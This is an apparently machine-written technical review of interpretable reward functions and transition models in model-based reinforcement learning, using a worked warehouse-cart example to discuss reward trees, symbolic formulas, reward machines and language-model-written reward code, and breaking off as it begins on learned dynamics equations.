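# Readable reward functions and transition models in model-based reinforcement learning, and whether they help people catch errors

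## Reward functions, transition models and what makes them readable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for the results. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also has a model of its surroundings, which it usually learns from experience. This model consists of a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a reward function, which scores each step. The agent tries to get the highest total score. A procedure called a planner uses both parts of the model to compare courses of action before the agent takes any of them.

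Many current systems store the model in a neural network, as thousands or millions of numbers that a person cannot interpret by looking at them. Some researchers instead learn the model as a decision tree, a set of equations, a list of rules or a short program, partly in the hope that someone could read it and find errors before the agent is put to use. Even if people can read such a model, reading it may not help them catch errors, so that claim needs its own evidence.

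### A cart on a wet floor

A reinforcement learning problem is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action.

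Take an invented example, a warehouse cart that has to bring a box to a packing bay two aisle sections away. Its state consists of three facts: the distance to the bay, the battery charge (0 to 4 units) and whether the floor is wet. It has three actions. The whole model fits in a few lines:

```
TRANSITION MODEL
slow     distance falls by 1, battery falls by 1
fast     needs 2 units of charge; battery falls by 2
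           dry floor:  distance falls by 2 (to no less than 0)
           wet floor:  the same with probability 0.8;
                       cart skids into the racking with probability 0.2
charge   battery rises to 4, distance stays the same

REWARD FUNCTION
every step                         -1
cart reaches the bay              +10
cart skids into the racking       -20
battery empty short of the bay    -20
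```

The trip ends when the cart arrives, crashes or runs flat. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and the agent tries to maximize the expected return. The cart example uses γ = 0.9.

A learning agent would have to estimate the 0.2 from experience. The simplest method is to count. If the cart has driven fast on a wet floor 40 times and skidded 8 times, the estimate is 8/40, or 0.2. Moerland and colleagues point out that a table of such counts grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, so larger problems need an approximation, now usually a neural network.

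### What the planner does with it

Suppose the cart has 3 units of charge and the floor is wet. Driving slowly costs 1 on the first step and brings 10 − 1 = 9 on the second, for a return of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. Driving fast brings 9 with probability 0.8 and −21 with probability 0.2, or 3.0 on average. The planner makes this comparison for every first action, assuming the best continuation after it:

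| Situation, two sections from the bay | Slow | Fast | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, 3 units of charge | 7.1 | **9.0** | 7.1 |
| Wet floor, 3 units of charge | **7.1** | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Wet floor, 1 unit of charge | −21.0 | not possible | **5.4** |

On the wet floor, the planner's choice depends on one number, the model's skid probability p. Driving fast is worth 9 − 30p, so the planner chooses it when p is below about 0.063.

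The search tree is the branching record of actions and predicted states behind such a table. A patient person could work out the cart's search tree on paper. AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go, whose rules are short enough for anyone to read, but its search is too large for people to read. Moerland and colleagues estimate that the program follows 1,600 simulated lines of play, each roughly 200 moves deep, before every real move, or about 320,000 calls to the model.

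Planning at the moment of decision is only one way to use a model, and an agent can also do without one. In model-free learning the cart would make a great many trips and adjust its policy, the rule that maps each state to an action, according to the rewards it received. It might end up driving very well without holding any prediction about skids that a person could inspect. The drawback is the number of trips. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the example of a robot whose joints wear out, and describe the remedy: the agent trains local estimates of the transition and reward functions and draws cheap imaginary experience from them. An early algorithm of this kind, Richard Sutton's Dyna, takes up to a hundred imaginary steps for every real one and learns its policy from both. A mistake in the model then reaches the behaviour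 by way of the training data. Correcting the line about wet floors afterwards would not correct a policy that had already learned from it, whereas a planner that consults the model on every trip would change course at once. (Moerland and colleagues reserve the name "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that learn a policy or value function covering all states, and call the other kind "planning over a learned model". Common usage is looser and covers both.)

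A newer use skips both planning and training. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents the source code of simulated environments and had them write control programs directly. The programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning on a range of benchmarks, with far less experience. Because the agents worked from the environment's own code, they did not have to deal with the errors of a learned model.

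### Readable model, readable policy, explanation afterwards

Zhang and colleagues observe that even perfect knowledge of how an environment works does not directly tell an agent how to act in it. A readable model therefore differs from a readable policy, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, covers the two under separate headings. For a cart two sections from the bay, the best policy is to charge if the battery holds less than 2 units, and otherwise to drive fast on a dry floor and slowly on a wet one. Someone who read only this policy could check what the cart will do. They could not tell whether the skid probability behind it was 0.2 or 0.07, since both lead to the same policy, or predict what the cart will do once the warehouse changes the penalty for a crash. Someone who read only the model could see every assumption,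 but would not know how the cart will behave until the planner had computed a policy.

A readable reward function or transition model differs from an explanation built afterwards for a model people cannot read. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats interpretability as a passive quality of the model and explainability as an outside procedure, usually applied after training. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build models people can understand in the first place. Her cases came from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, but two recent studies illustrate the difficulty with transition models.

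A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to test whether they can recover some quantity from it. They score it by R², where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two neural world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. For one of the models, IRIS, the probes recovered the paddle's position in Breakout almost perfectly, but the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 and its vertical position with an R² of only 0.58. Zhang then shifted the network's activity along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, which Zhang took as evidence that the network uses these quantities. But the paper reports no comparison with shifts in random directions, and larger shifts in almost any direction might also change the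 predictions more.

Liao and Cao (2026) did make that comparison in *The Objective Decides*. They trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum, and a probe could read the pendulum's energy from the network with an R² of 1.00. When they overwrote that energy value with one from a different state, the prediction did not change to match (a correlation of −0.01), and the effect was no larger than that of a random change. The network was not using the energy value the probe had found to make its predictions. Liao and Cao caution that a network may hold the same quantity in several places, in which case overwriting one copy would understate its role. Still, an engineer would have had no good reason to conclude from the probe that the network would take energy into account in new conditions. This mistake cannot arise with the cart's model, because the line about wet floors is itself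 the computation that produces the prediction, and deleting it would make the cart drive fast on wet floors.

### What readability depends on

Zhang and colleagues define a readable world model as an accessible, interpretable representation of an environment's mechanisms that coding agents can examine directly and reason over. People read more slowly than coding agents, and a model must meet stricter conditions to be readable to them.

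In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) set out the distinctions that most later work follows. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and step through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each of its parts (inputs, parameters, calculations) has an intuitive explanation. The cart's model is both. If "floor is wet" were replaced with "feature 17 exceeds 0.4", the model would be just as short and a person could still work out its output by hand, but nobody could say whether the rule was true.

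A model's form alone does not guarantee that it is readable. Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that "simulatable" can refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for a single prediction. These can differ greatly. For example, a full binary tree ten levels deep reaches each prediction after ten yes-or-no questions, but it has 1,024 leaves. Checking one prediction takes a minute, but someone looking for errors usually needs to check every leaf, which takes at least an afternoon.

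A model's simulatability can be measured, but there is no agreed method. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. More often, researchers design models to be simulatable and assume that they are. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for instance, caps the depth of its decision trees and searches for short mathematical expressions. These are sensible design choices, but finding out whether people read such models correctly requires experiments with people.

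Simulatability is probably too high a standard for a whole reinforcement learning system. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* says that simulating everything at once may be hard in practical problems, and proposes judging the parts separately. A system might then combine a simulatable reward function with a transition model that is only decomposable. The survey also found less research on readable rewards (e.g. reward trees) than on readable transition models (e.g. programs, or code world models), although it considers rewards at least as important for understanding why an agent acts as it does.

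Researchers do not ordinarily measure any of this. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by the visual fidelity of its generated frames, and a reinforcement learning practitioner by whether it improves performance on the task. A model can do well on either measure even if no one can check it.

### Checking against what?

NASA's systems engineering handbook distinguishes verification, which shows that a product complies with its stated requirements, from validation, which shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. If the warehouse requires that the cart never drive fast on a wet floor, an engineer can verify from the policy whether it complies. Validation would check whether that requirement captures what the staff want. They may care far more about the cart blocking a fire door, which no requirement mentions.

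Verification can be exact only if the requirement is. A common language for this is linear temporal logic, which *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow such requirements, credits to Pnueli's work of 1977. It adds operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Always", written G, requires a condition to hold at every step from now on. "Eventually", written F, requires it to hold at least once. For the cart:

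- G(¬skid): at every step, the cart is not skidding.
- F(at_bay): at some step, the cart is at the bay.

The "always" formula here is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, and the "eventually" formula is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. A cart that never moves satisfies G(¬skid), so designers often require both kinds of property. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) does this with the formula G(¬bomb) ∧ F(goal), for an agent that has to reach a goal without entering a cell that holds a bomb. The original logic deals with runs that never end, so a log of a cart that has yet to arrive can't show that F(at_bay) is false, because the cart might still arrive later. Robotics researchers therefore tend to use a version for finite runs. In *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for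 robot arms, "eventually" means before the recorded run ends.

### Where an error can sit

Papers on readable models often infer safety directly from readability. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) states that representing a model as a graph of transitions between meaningful states "allows for its verification, validation, and adjustment". The experiments it mentions alongside that claim measured speed and performance in Breakout. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), on automated guided vehicles, states that world models let operators inspect predictions and intervene if they look unrealistic, and let developers tell a faulty model from a faulty policy. Both claims are plausible, but they assume that a person will notice when something is wrong.

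The cart example shows how an error in a readable model can be hard to notice, since a wrong probability may look as plausible as the right one. Suppose the cart has made only 20 fast trips on wet floors and skidded once. Its model then has a skid probability of 0.05, and the planner calculates an expected return of 7.5 for driving fast and 7.1 for driving slowly, so the cart drives fast. If the real skid probability is 0.2, the true expected return from driving fast is 3.0. At that rate, 20 trips would produce at most one skid about 7% of the time.

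The probability can also be right while the value of "wet" is wrong, for example if the moisture sensor is by the loading door and the puddle is in the aisle. The cart then drives fast through the puddle even though every line of the model is true. The planner can also be at fault, even when the model and sensor are correct. A planner that looks only one step ahead compares −1 for driving slowly, −1 for charging and 3.0 for driving fast, and chooses to drive fast.

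The reward function also has a gap, since no line covers people. On a dry floor, the planner will send the cart at full speed past anyone standing in the aisle. A reader who checks each line will find nothing false, because the error is an omission.

The fault may lie in the reward function, the transition model, the meaning of a symbol or the planner, and it does harm unless someone finds it before the cart reaches the puddle. How often do people who can read the model find such faults in time, and which ways of checking help them?

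## Learning a reward function in readable form

The cart's reward function has four lines, and someone who knew the warehouse could write them in a minute. Reward functions for most tasks are harder to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

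Designers can instead learn the reward function from information that people find easier to give. They must decide what information to ask for, which features of the situation the reward function can use, and what form it should take. Each choice limits what a reader can later find in the learned function.

### What people can supply

Experts often recognise good work without being able to say what makes it good. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, designed a method for fast-jet pilots around this fact. An expert watches two simulated flights and picks the better one. This is easy for the expert, but each comparison provides little information because it only shows which flight was better overall.

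A demonstration provides more information. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for a reward function under which an expert's recorded behaviour is the best available. Usually, many reward functions fit. Suppose an expert always drives the cart slowly on the wet floor, two sections from the bay with 3 units of charge. Slow driving returns 7.1. Even if the crash penalty were 0 instead of 20, fast driving would return only 7.0, because a crash would still prevent the delivery. Slow driving is therefore the best choice whether the penalty is 0, 20 or 2,000, and a year of recordings from that stretch of aisle would not distinguish these penalties.

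People can also describe the task in words and have a language model turn the description into a reward function. This option takes the least effort, but it works only to the extent that people can say what they want.

With comparisons and demonstrations, someone also has to choose the features the reward function can use. For the aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues chose 30 after consulting engineers, including altitude, roll and the distance to another aircraft. A learned rule can use only these features. If the cart's features leave out the distance to the nearest person, no number of comparisons will produce a rule about people. The algorithm will instead attribute the staff's preferences to other features that happen to vary with them, perhaps the aisle or the battery level.

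### Turning comparisons into numbers

Someone who prefers one trip to another has not said by how much, or which step decided it. To get from such answers to rewards, researchers assume a rule for how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

```
P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(G1 - G2) / β))
```

G1 and G2 are the returns of the two trajectories (recorded sequences of steps), calculated as undiscounted sums of rewards. The temperature β sets how often people make mistakes. With β = 1, predicted returns of 3 and 1 imply that people prefer the first trajectory with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. With β = 2, this probability falls to 73%. As β approaches 0, the probability that people prefer the trajectory with the higher return approaches 100%.

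Training chooses rewards that make the recorded answers likely. The error for each answer is usually measured as −log P. If the model predicts an 88% chance that the person will pick one trajectory and they do, the error is 0.13. If they pick the other, the error is 2.13, so confident mistakes add much more to the total error.

The formula contains only the difference between the returns, so returns of 103 and 101 also give 88%. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one trajectory is than another, but not how good either of them is.

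### A reward tree by hand

A reward tree applies yes-or-no tests to the features of a single step and gives the step the reward at the leaf it reaches. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a way to learn such trees from comparisons. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined the method into four stages: return estimation, leaf rewards, growth and pruning. In the cart example, the hand-written reward function had no line about people. Suppose the staff compare recorded trips and tend to prefer those in which the cart keeps its distance from people.

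**Return estimation.** The staff repeatedly compare three trips, A, B and C, of four steps each. They prefer A to B 88% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and A to C 98% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the returns of A and B differ by 2, as do those of B and C, so returns of 4, 2 and 0 fit.

| Trip | Estimated return | Steps within 2 m of a person | Steps with battery below 2 |
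|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

**Leaf rewards.** Nobody said which steps of trip C were bad, so the method spreads each trip's return evenly over its steps: 1 per step for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The reward at a leaf is the average of these values over the steps that land there. In a tree whose only question is whether a person is within 2 m, four steps land in the "yes" leaf, one from B and three from C, averaging 0.5/4 = 0.125. The other eight land in the "no" leaf, averaging (4 + 1.5 + 0)/8, or about 0.69. Adding up the leaf rewards along each trip gives 2.75 for A, 2.19 for B and 1.06 for C, which matches the staff's order of preference.

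The algorithm grows the tree from a single leaf, where every step earns 0.5 and all three trips tie. It then tries every feature at every threshold and keeps the split that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. Splitting on low battery would give totals of 2.17 for A, 1.83 for B and 2.00 for C, which puts B and C in the wrong order. Splitting on people gets all three pairs right, so the algorithm keeps that split. It continues until no single split reduces the errors or the tree reaches a size limit.

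**Pruning.** The algorithm then merges leaves back together one pair at a time, and picks the version with the lowest sum of errors and a small charge per leaf. The cart's tree has nothing to prune:

```
person within 2 m?
    yes    0.13
    no     0.69
```

A reader can see from this tree that the cart earns more reward per step by keeping its distance. But both leaves give positive rewards, so if trips can vary in length, a cart that circles an empty aisle for 100 steps earns 69, while the best delivery in the data earns 2.75. Subtracting 1 from both leaves would lower every four-step trip by 4 and leave every predicted comparison unchanged, but each extra step would then reduce the cart's total reward, giving it an incentive to finish. Bewley and colleagues shift their return estimates so that all have the same sign, positive or negative. Someone has to choose the sign, because the comparisons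 do not determine which one suits the task.

### What a tree costs in performance

Bewley and colleagues tested reward trees on three simulated tasks for a fast jet. In Follow, the jet has to turn and join another aircraft on a straight path. In Chase, it has to keep an erratic aircraft in sight at a set distance without dropping below a safe altitude. In Land, it has to approach a runway.

The comparisons came from "oracles", hand-written reward functions that stand in for a person's taste, rather than from pilots. For Chase, the oracle penalizes the jet for deviating from a distance of 20, for rolling, and for losing the line of sight, and subtracts another 100 whenever altitude falls below 50. Using oracles makes it possible to measure how well a learned reward recovers the true one. It also guarantees that the 30 features are sufficient, since each oracle uses only features from that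 list.

The researchers gave each method 1,000 comparisons over 200 flights and repeated every experiment ten times. They measured the loss in performance from training on the learned reward instead of the true one, on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means that the agent flies no better than at random. These are the medians:

| Task | Neural network | Tree, split to reduce wrong comparisons | Tree, split by variance |
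|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The last column shows Bewley and Lecue's original rule for choosing splits, which groups steps from trips with similar estimated returns. Switching to a rule that counts wrong comparisons more than halved the loss on two of the three tasks. The better trees had about 20 leaves and still cost something on every task, from 4% to 12% of the gap between good and random flying. (The network's negative score on Chase means its agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way.)

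The loss was largest on Follow, whose true reward is a weighted sum. That makes sense, since a tree has to approximate a smoothly changing reward with a series of constant values. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees may do relatively better as the true reward gets more complicated and less smooth, though three tasks are too few to establish this.

On Follow and Land, the trees predicted which option was preferred in each comparison better than the networks did, but the agents trained on the trees flew worse. A reward function's good fit to people's stated preferences is therefore weak evidence that an agent trained on that function will behave well.

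Real people would give fewer and less reliable answers, so the researchers also tested limited and corrupted labels. Performance did not drop much with a quarter of the comparisons or a quarter of the flights, and about 20% of the answers could be wrong before it fell significantly. They also simulated a judge who mostly remembers the end of a flight. Networks stayed ahead in most of these tests, but their lead tended to shrink on most measures as conditions got harder. These results are encouraging, but people's mistakes are unlikely to be as random as simulated ones, since staff who never look at the far end of the warehouse, for example, will make the same mistake every time.

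The best Chase tree has 17 leaves. It includes the altitude threshold of 50 and assigns low reward below it, and the agent broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The tree lacks the ideal distance of 20, and the lowest distance in any of its rules is 43.3. It also uses features that play no part in the true reward, a sign of causal confusion, which a later section discusses. Despite these flaws, the agent trained on the tree did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.

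The system's reward tree is readable, but its transition model is not. The agent uses the tree to plan ten steps ahead, predicting how the aircraft will fly with five neural networks that the researchers trained beforehand on 100,000 random steps. Because the tree and the networks are separate, the networks don't need retraining when the tree changes.

### Trees that read pixels

Reward trees need named features, which camera images don't provide. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) replaced the yes-or-no question at each branch with a probability of going left, computed from a weighted sum of the inputs. The "soft" reward is the average of the leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. The "hard" reward uses only the leaf on the most likely path. If a step goes left with probability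 0.7 to a leaf worth 1, and otherwise right to a leaf worth 0, its soft reward is 0.7 and its hard reward is 1.

Small changes in the weights now produce small changes in the reward, so gradient descent can train the whole tree at once on the Bradley-Terry error. Training doesn't require separate growth and pruning stages or hand-designed features.

Kalra and Brown tried this on grids in which each cell shows a handwritten digit whose value is the true reward. The agent sees only the images. With digits from 0 to 9, agents reached 97.3% of the best possible return when trained on the soft reward and 92.9% when trained on the hard reward, compared with 97.7% for a neural network. The leaves of these trees could take any value in a range. With trees that had to choose from a fixed list of rewards, agents reached only 79.6%.

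The gap was wider on two Atari games. The researchers compared interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. In Breakout, the best soft tree scored 29.3, the best hard tree 16.6 and the neural network 48.9. In Beam Rider, the corresponding scores were 94.9, 64.1 and 254.9.

A digit tree is much harder to read than the aircraft tree. A branch in the aircraft tree might test whether altitude is below 50, while a branch in a digit tree is a weighted sum of 784 pixels. A digit tree four levels deep has 15 branches, or nearly 12,000 weights. To interpret a branch, Kalra and Brown draw a heatmap of the pixels that matter, or show the images that it sends most strongly left and right. Readable models are meant to make such after-the-fact explanations unnecessary. The explanations worked well for the two-level tree on digits from 0 to 3, where one branch visibly separates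 digits with a vertical stroke from rounder ones, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to say how the four-level tree sorts its inputs. The soft reward is even harder to interpret, because every leaf contributes to every output and there is no single path to follow. They conclude that there is a trade-off between performance and readability here, at least on complex tasks.

### Formulas from expert behaviour

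A smooth relation such as "slow down as you get closer" is clumsy to express as a tree, but a formula can express it in a few symbols. Symbolic regression finds such a formula by building many small expressions from variables, constants and operators, scoring each, and altering and recombining the best. When the data are expert demonstrations, a natural score is how often the formula ranks the expert's choice above the alternatives, minus a penalty for length.

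Suppose an expert drives the cart at speed 2 when the nearest person is 4 m away, at speed 1 when the person is 2 m away, and stops at half a metre. Write v for speed and d for distance:

| Candidate reward | Best speed at 4 m | At 2 m | At 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| v − v/d | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| v − v²/d | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last formula reproduces all three of the expert's choices. It is also a plausible rule, rewarding speed but applying a penalty that grows with the square of the speed and shrinks with distance. A reader can work out what the formula implies in cases the expert never showed, and some of those implications are bad. For example, with nobody within 40 m, it favours a speed of 20. A tree would instead have repeated the reward of its outermost leaf, which is cruder but less prone to extremes.

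A designer can start the search by writing the structure of the reward and leaving blanks for the numbers. An algorithm then infers the values that best separate the expert's trajectories from others. The reader gets a familiar structure, but the algorithm cannot add anything the designer did not think to include.

*Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early use of symbolic regression to learn rewards without an expert. The method searches for small trees of arithmetic and logical operators that turn an agent's observations into a reward at every step, for tasks whose own reward is too rare to learn from easily. The paper suggests that such rewards would be easier to verify formally than networks with several thousand parameters. The policy trained on them was still a neural network.

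### Reward machines

All the forms so far score one step at a time, but some tasks depend on what happened earlier. In a standard example, an agent on an office floor, laid out as a 12 by 9 grid, has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Arriving at the office earns a reward of 1 if the agent has already been to the coffee machine and 0 if it hasn't. No function of the agent's position alone can express this, because the position is the same in both cases.

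A reward machine adds the missing memory. It consists of a few states and rules for moving between them when named events occur:

```
START        coffee               ->  HAS COFFEE   reward 0
HAS COFFEE   office               ->  DONE         reward 1
either one   forbidden cell       ->  FAILED       reward 0
otherwise    stay in the same state                reward 0
```

When the agent's input includes both its position and the machine's state, the reward again depends only on the present, so ordinary reinforcement learning or planning works.

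People can write such machines by hand, and algorithms can infer them from traces, which list the events seen in each attempt. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) sort traces by whether they reached the goal, ended in failure or are incomplete. A machine fits the data if goal traces end in its accepting state, failures end in its rejecting state, and incomplete traces end in neither.

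Three short traces show where the states come from. The trace "coffee, office" reached the goal, but "coffee" alone and "office" alone did not. If the machine had only the states START and DONE, each event on its own would have to leave it in START. But then "coffee, office" would also end in START, although it reached the goal. The machine therefore needs a third state to record that "coffee" has occurred.

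Parac and colleagues use a logic-programming system to search for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the traces. The agent keeps training, and whenever it produces a trace that the current machine probably gets wrong, the system learns a new machine. Other researchers have used local search, hidden Markov models, integer linear programming and classical methods for learning automata, according to *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

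Most of this work assumes that the agent detects events perfectly. Suppose that a coffee detector fires 90% of the time at the one coffee cell and 5% of the time everywhere else. An agent that visits all 108 cells equally often will be at the coffee cell for only about 14% of the detector's signals. Treating every signal as true would produce a machine with nonsensical rules. Parac and colleagues therefore attach a probability to each event and let the search leave a trace unexplained for a penalty, which is smaller for more doubtful traces. Their agents performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network to track the past.

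Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer reward machines from states and policies, without observed rewards or event labels. They demonstrate this in grid worlds. It saves a good deal of work, but a machine learned this way has no names like "coffee", so someone would have to work out what each state stands for before reading it.

### Reward code written by language models

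Since 2023, much of the research on readable rewards has moved to programs written by language models. This line of work began with *Eureka*, in which Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a robot simulator and a short description of a task, and had it write 16 candidate reward functions. They trained an agent on each one and picked the winner using a separate fitness function, such as whether the robot completed the task. They then gave GPT-4 a text summary of how each component of the winning reward had changed during training, and had it write 16 revisions. Each search had five rounds, and they ran five independent searches per task, for a total of 400 training runs.

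Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by the tasks' expert designers on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, and the average normalized improvement across all 29 was 52%. On a subset of the tasks, giving GPT-4 only the fitness scores, without the text summaries, lowered the average result by 28.6%. Most of the rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' versions, and a few that correlated negatively still performed much better than those versions. Someone who compared the code with what they would have written might therefore recognise little of it.

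The paper prints one of these programs, a short one with named components, for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a goal orientation. One component, which the search added as an improvement, is called the angular velocity penalty. It is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above that. The penalty is therefore largest just above the threshold. The agent loses 0.12 at a speed of 0.6, but only about 0.001 at 1.5, so either the minus sign or the name is wrong. The search doesn't detect such mismatches because it selects rewards by the fitness of the trained agent and never checks whether a component does what its name suggests.

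Two related systems, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards, appeared in the same year. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Text2Reward revises its programs in response to human feedback, and Language to Rewards passes its reward to a planner that already has a model of the robot's physics. Eureka and most of its successors instead use the reward to train a neural policy, so correcting the code means retraining the policy.

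Later systems mostly improve the search. Eureka builds each round on the best reward of the round before, so one bad round can lose a good design. *RF-Agent* (2026) treats the candidates as a branching tree to which the search can return. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, keep a pool of the five best rewards found so far, and prompt the language model in different roles to invent new terms, stabilise the current best or combine two good designs. They compared the methods on six robot tasks with the same language model throughout. Their scale puts a bare success signal at 0 and the expert-written reward at 1:

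| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Eureka (2023) | 1.46 |
| REvolve (2025) | 1.85 |
| RF-Agent (2026) | 2.15 |
| R2E (2026) | 2.49 |

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores individual reward components instead of whole programs. Each component has a name, a list of inputs and a plain-language statement of its purpose, and the reward is a weighted sum of the components. This is probably the most readable version of reward code so far, although the purpose was to reuse good components. On 17 tasks, MLREF had the highest averages, 25.2% above the next best method in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. However, Eureka had the best mean score on eight of the tasks, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. A few large wins raised MLREF's averages considerably, including one on a cabinet-opening task where it scored 0.997 and the runner-up 0.701.

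All these scores depend on a fitness function, which can miss what people care about. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid robot that walks up to a package, stands behind it and pushes it gently to a target. The agent trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target, which counts as success. In their system, a vision-language model watches videos of the trained agent and reports which parts of the instruction the agent failed to follow. When the robot pushed with its torso in one round, the revised code multiplied the reward for moving the package by the weaker of the two hands' contact signals, so the robot got that reward only if it used both hands.

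On four humanoid tasks, this raised the score for following instructions from 0.47 to 0.70, but its success rate was slightly lower than Eureka's. Another vision-language model gave those scores, so they are not direct evidence of what people would think. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks the two methods were close, at 0.95 and 0.87. Video of the trained agent exposed the faults, although the code was already readable.

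### Matching the form to the task, and signs of trouble

A tree suits people who can judge behaviour but not explain it, as long as someone can list the right features. It is the easiest form to trace back to its evidence, because each leaf reward is an average over particular steps of particular trips. A differentiable tree doesn't need a list of features, but past two or three levels it is hardly more readable than a network. Formulas work best when a few measured quantities trade off smoothly. Reward machines work best when order matters, and they combine well with the other forms, since a tree or formula can score the steps within each state. Reward code has the best results on hard robot tasks and can express almost anything, but it has no built-in limit on length or complexity. It also usually needs a simulator, a fitness function and many training runs.

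Comparisons can reveal a missing feature while the reward is still being learned. If two trips match on every listed feature, the Bradley-Terry model must predict 50%, whatever the rewards are. If staff choose the same trip nine times out of ten, they are responding to something that isn't on the list, and adding leaves to the tree won't help because both trips will still land in the same leaf.

Oversized trees tend to have leaves that contain very little data. One leaf of the 17-leaf Chase tree contained a single step, taken from one of the best flights in the data. The step was far from the other aircraft and did not deserve its high reward, but it had received credit for the whole flight. Counting the steps in each leaf would have flagged this one, and it takes no expertise. A sudden early jump in the number of leaves is another warning sign. The variance-based trees grew quickly on the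 first few comparisons and later levelled off or shrank, while the better-performing trees grew more slowly. In Kalra and Brown's Atari trees, some leaves never received any input.

Fixing the reward too early is harder to notice, because training can look stable. In Bewley and Lecue's original method, each new batch of comparisons extended the existing tree, so a poor first question stayed at the top permanently. Bewley and colleagues found that this locked the tree into bad early solutions, and they now regrow it from a single leaf after every update. The rules still stabilise as comparisons accumulate. If the top of a tree never changes while its error on new comparisons stays high, it is worth regrowing the tree from scratch to see whether the same question returns to the top.

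Reward code can also fail by changing too much. On one catching task in Liu and colleagues' experiments, Eureka's results fell sharply after a strong first round. MLREF guards against this by returning to the previous set of components when every new version does clearly worse. Versions of MLREF with one mechanism removed often produced rewards that scored well during the search but worse in the final test, so the score used to select a reward is a poor guide to its quality. Components can also conflict. Lee and colleagues' humanoid was supposed to catch a basketball and throw it into the hoop, but the reward for catching consistently discouraged it from trying to throw. Each component was reasonable by itself, and the conflict appeared only after an agent trained on their sum.

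## Learning dynamics as equations

The cart's transition model fits in a few rules because the cart moves between whole aisle sections. Engineers usually describe continuous motion, such as that of a robot arm or an aircraft, with equations that give each quantity's rate of change. An algorithm can learn such equations from recordings. Sparse regression picks the terms from a list written by a person, while symbolic regression, which can also learn rewards, builds the terms itself.

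Take a pendulum with a motor at its pivot and a weight one metre away. Let θ be its angle from hanging straight down, in radians, ω its angular velocity and u the acceleration that the motor adds. The true equation is:

```
angular acceleration = -9.8 sin(θ) - 0.1 ω + u
```

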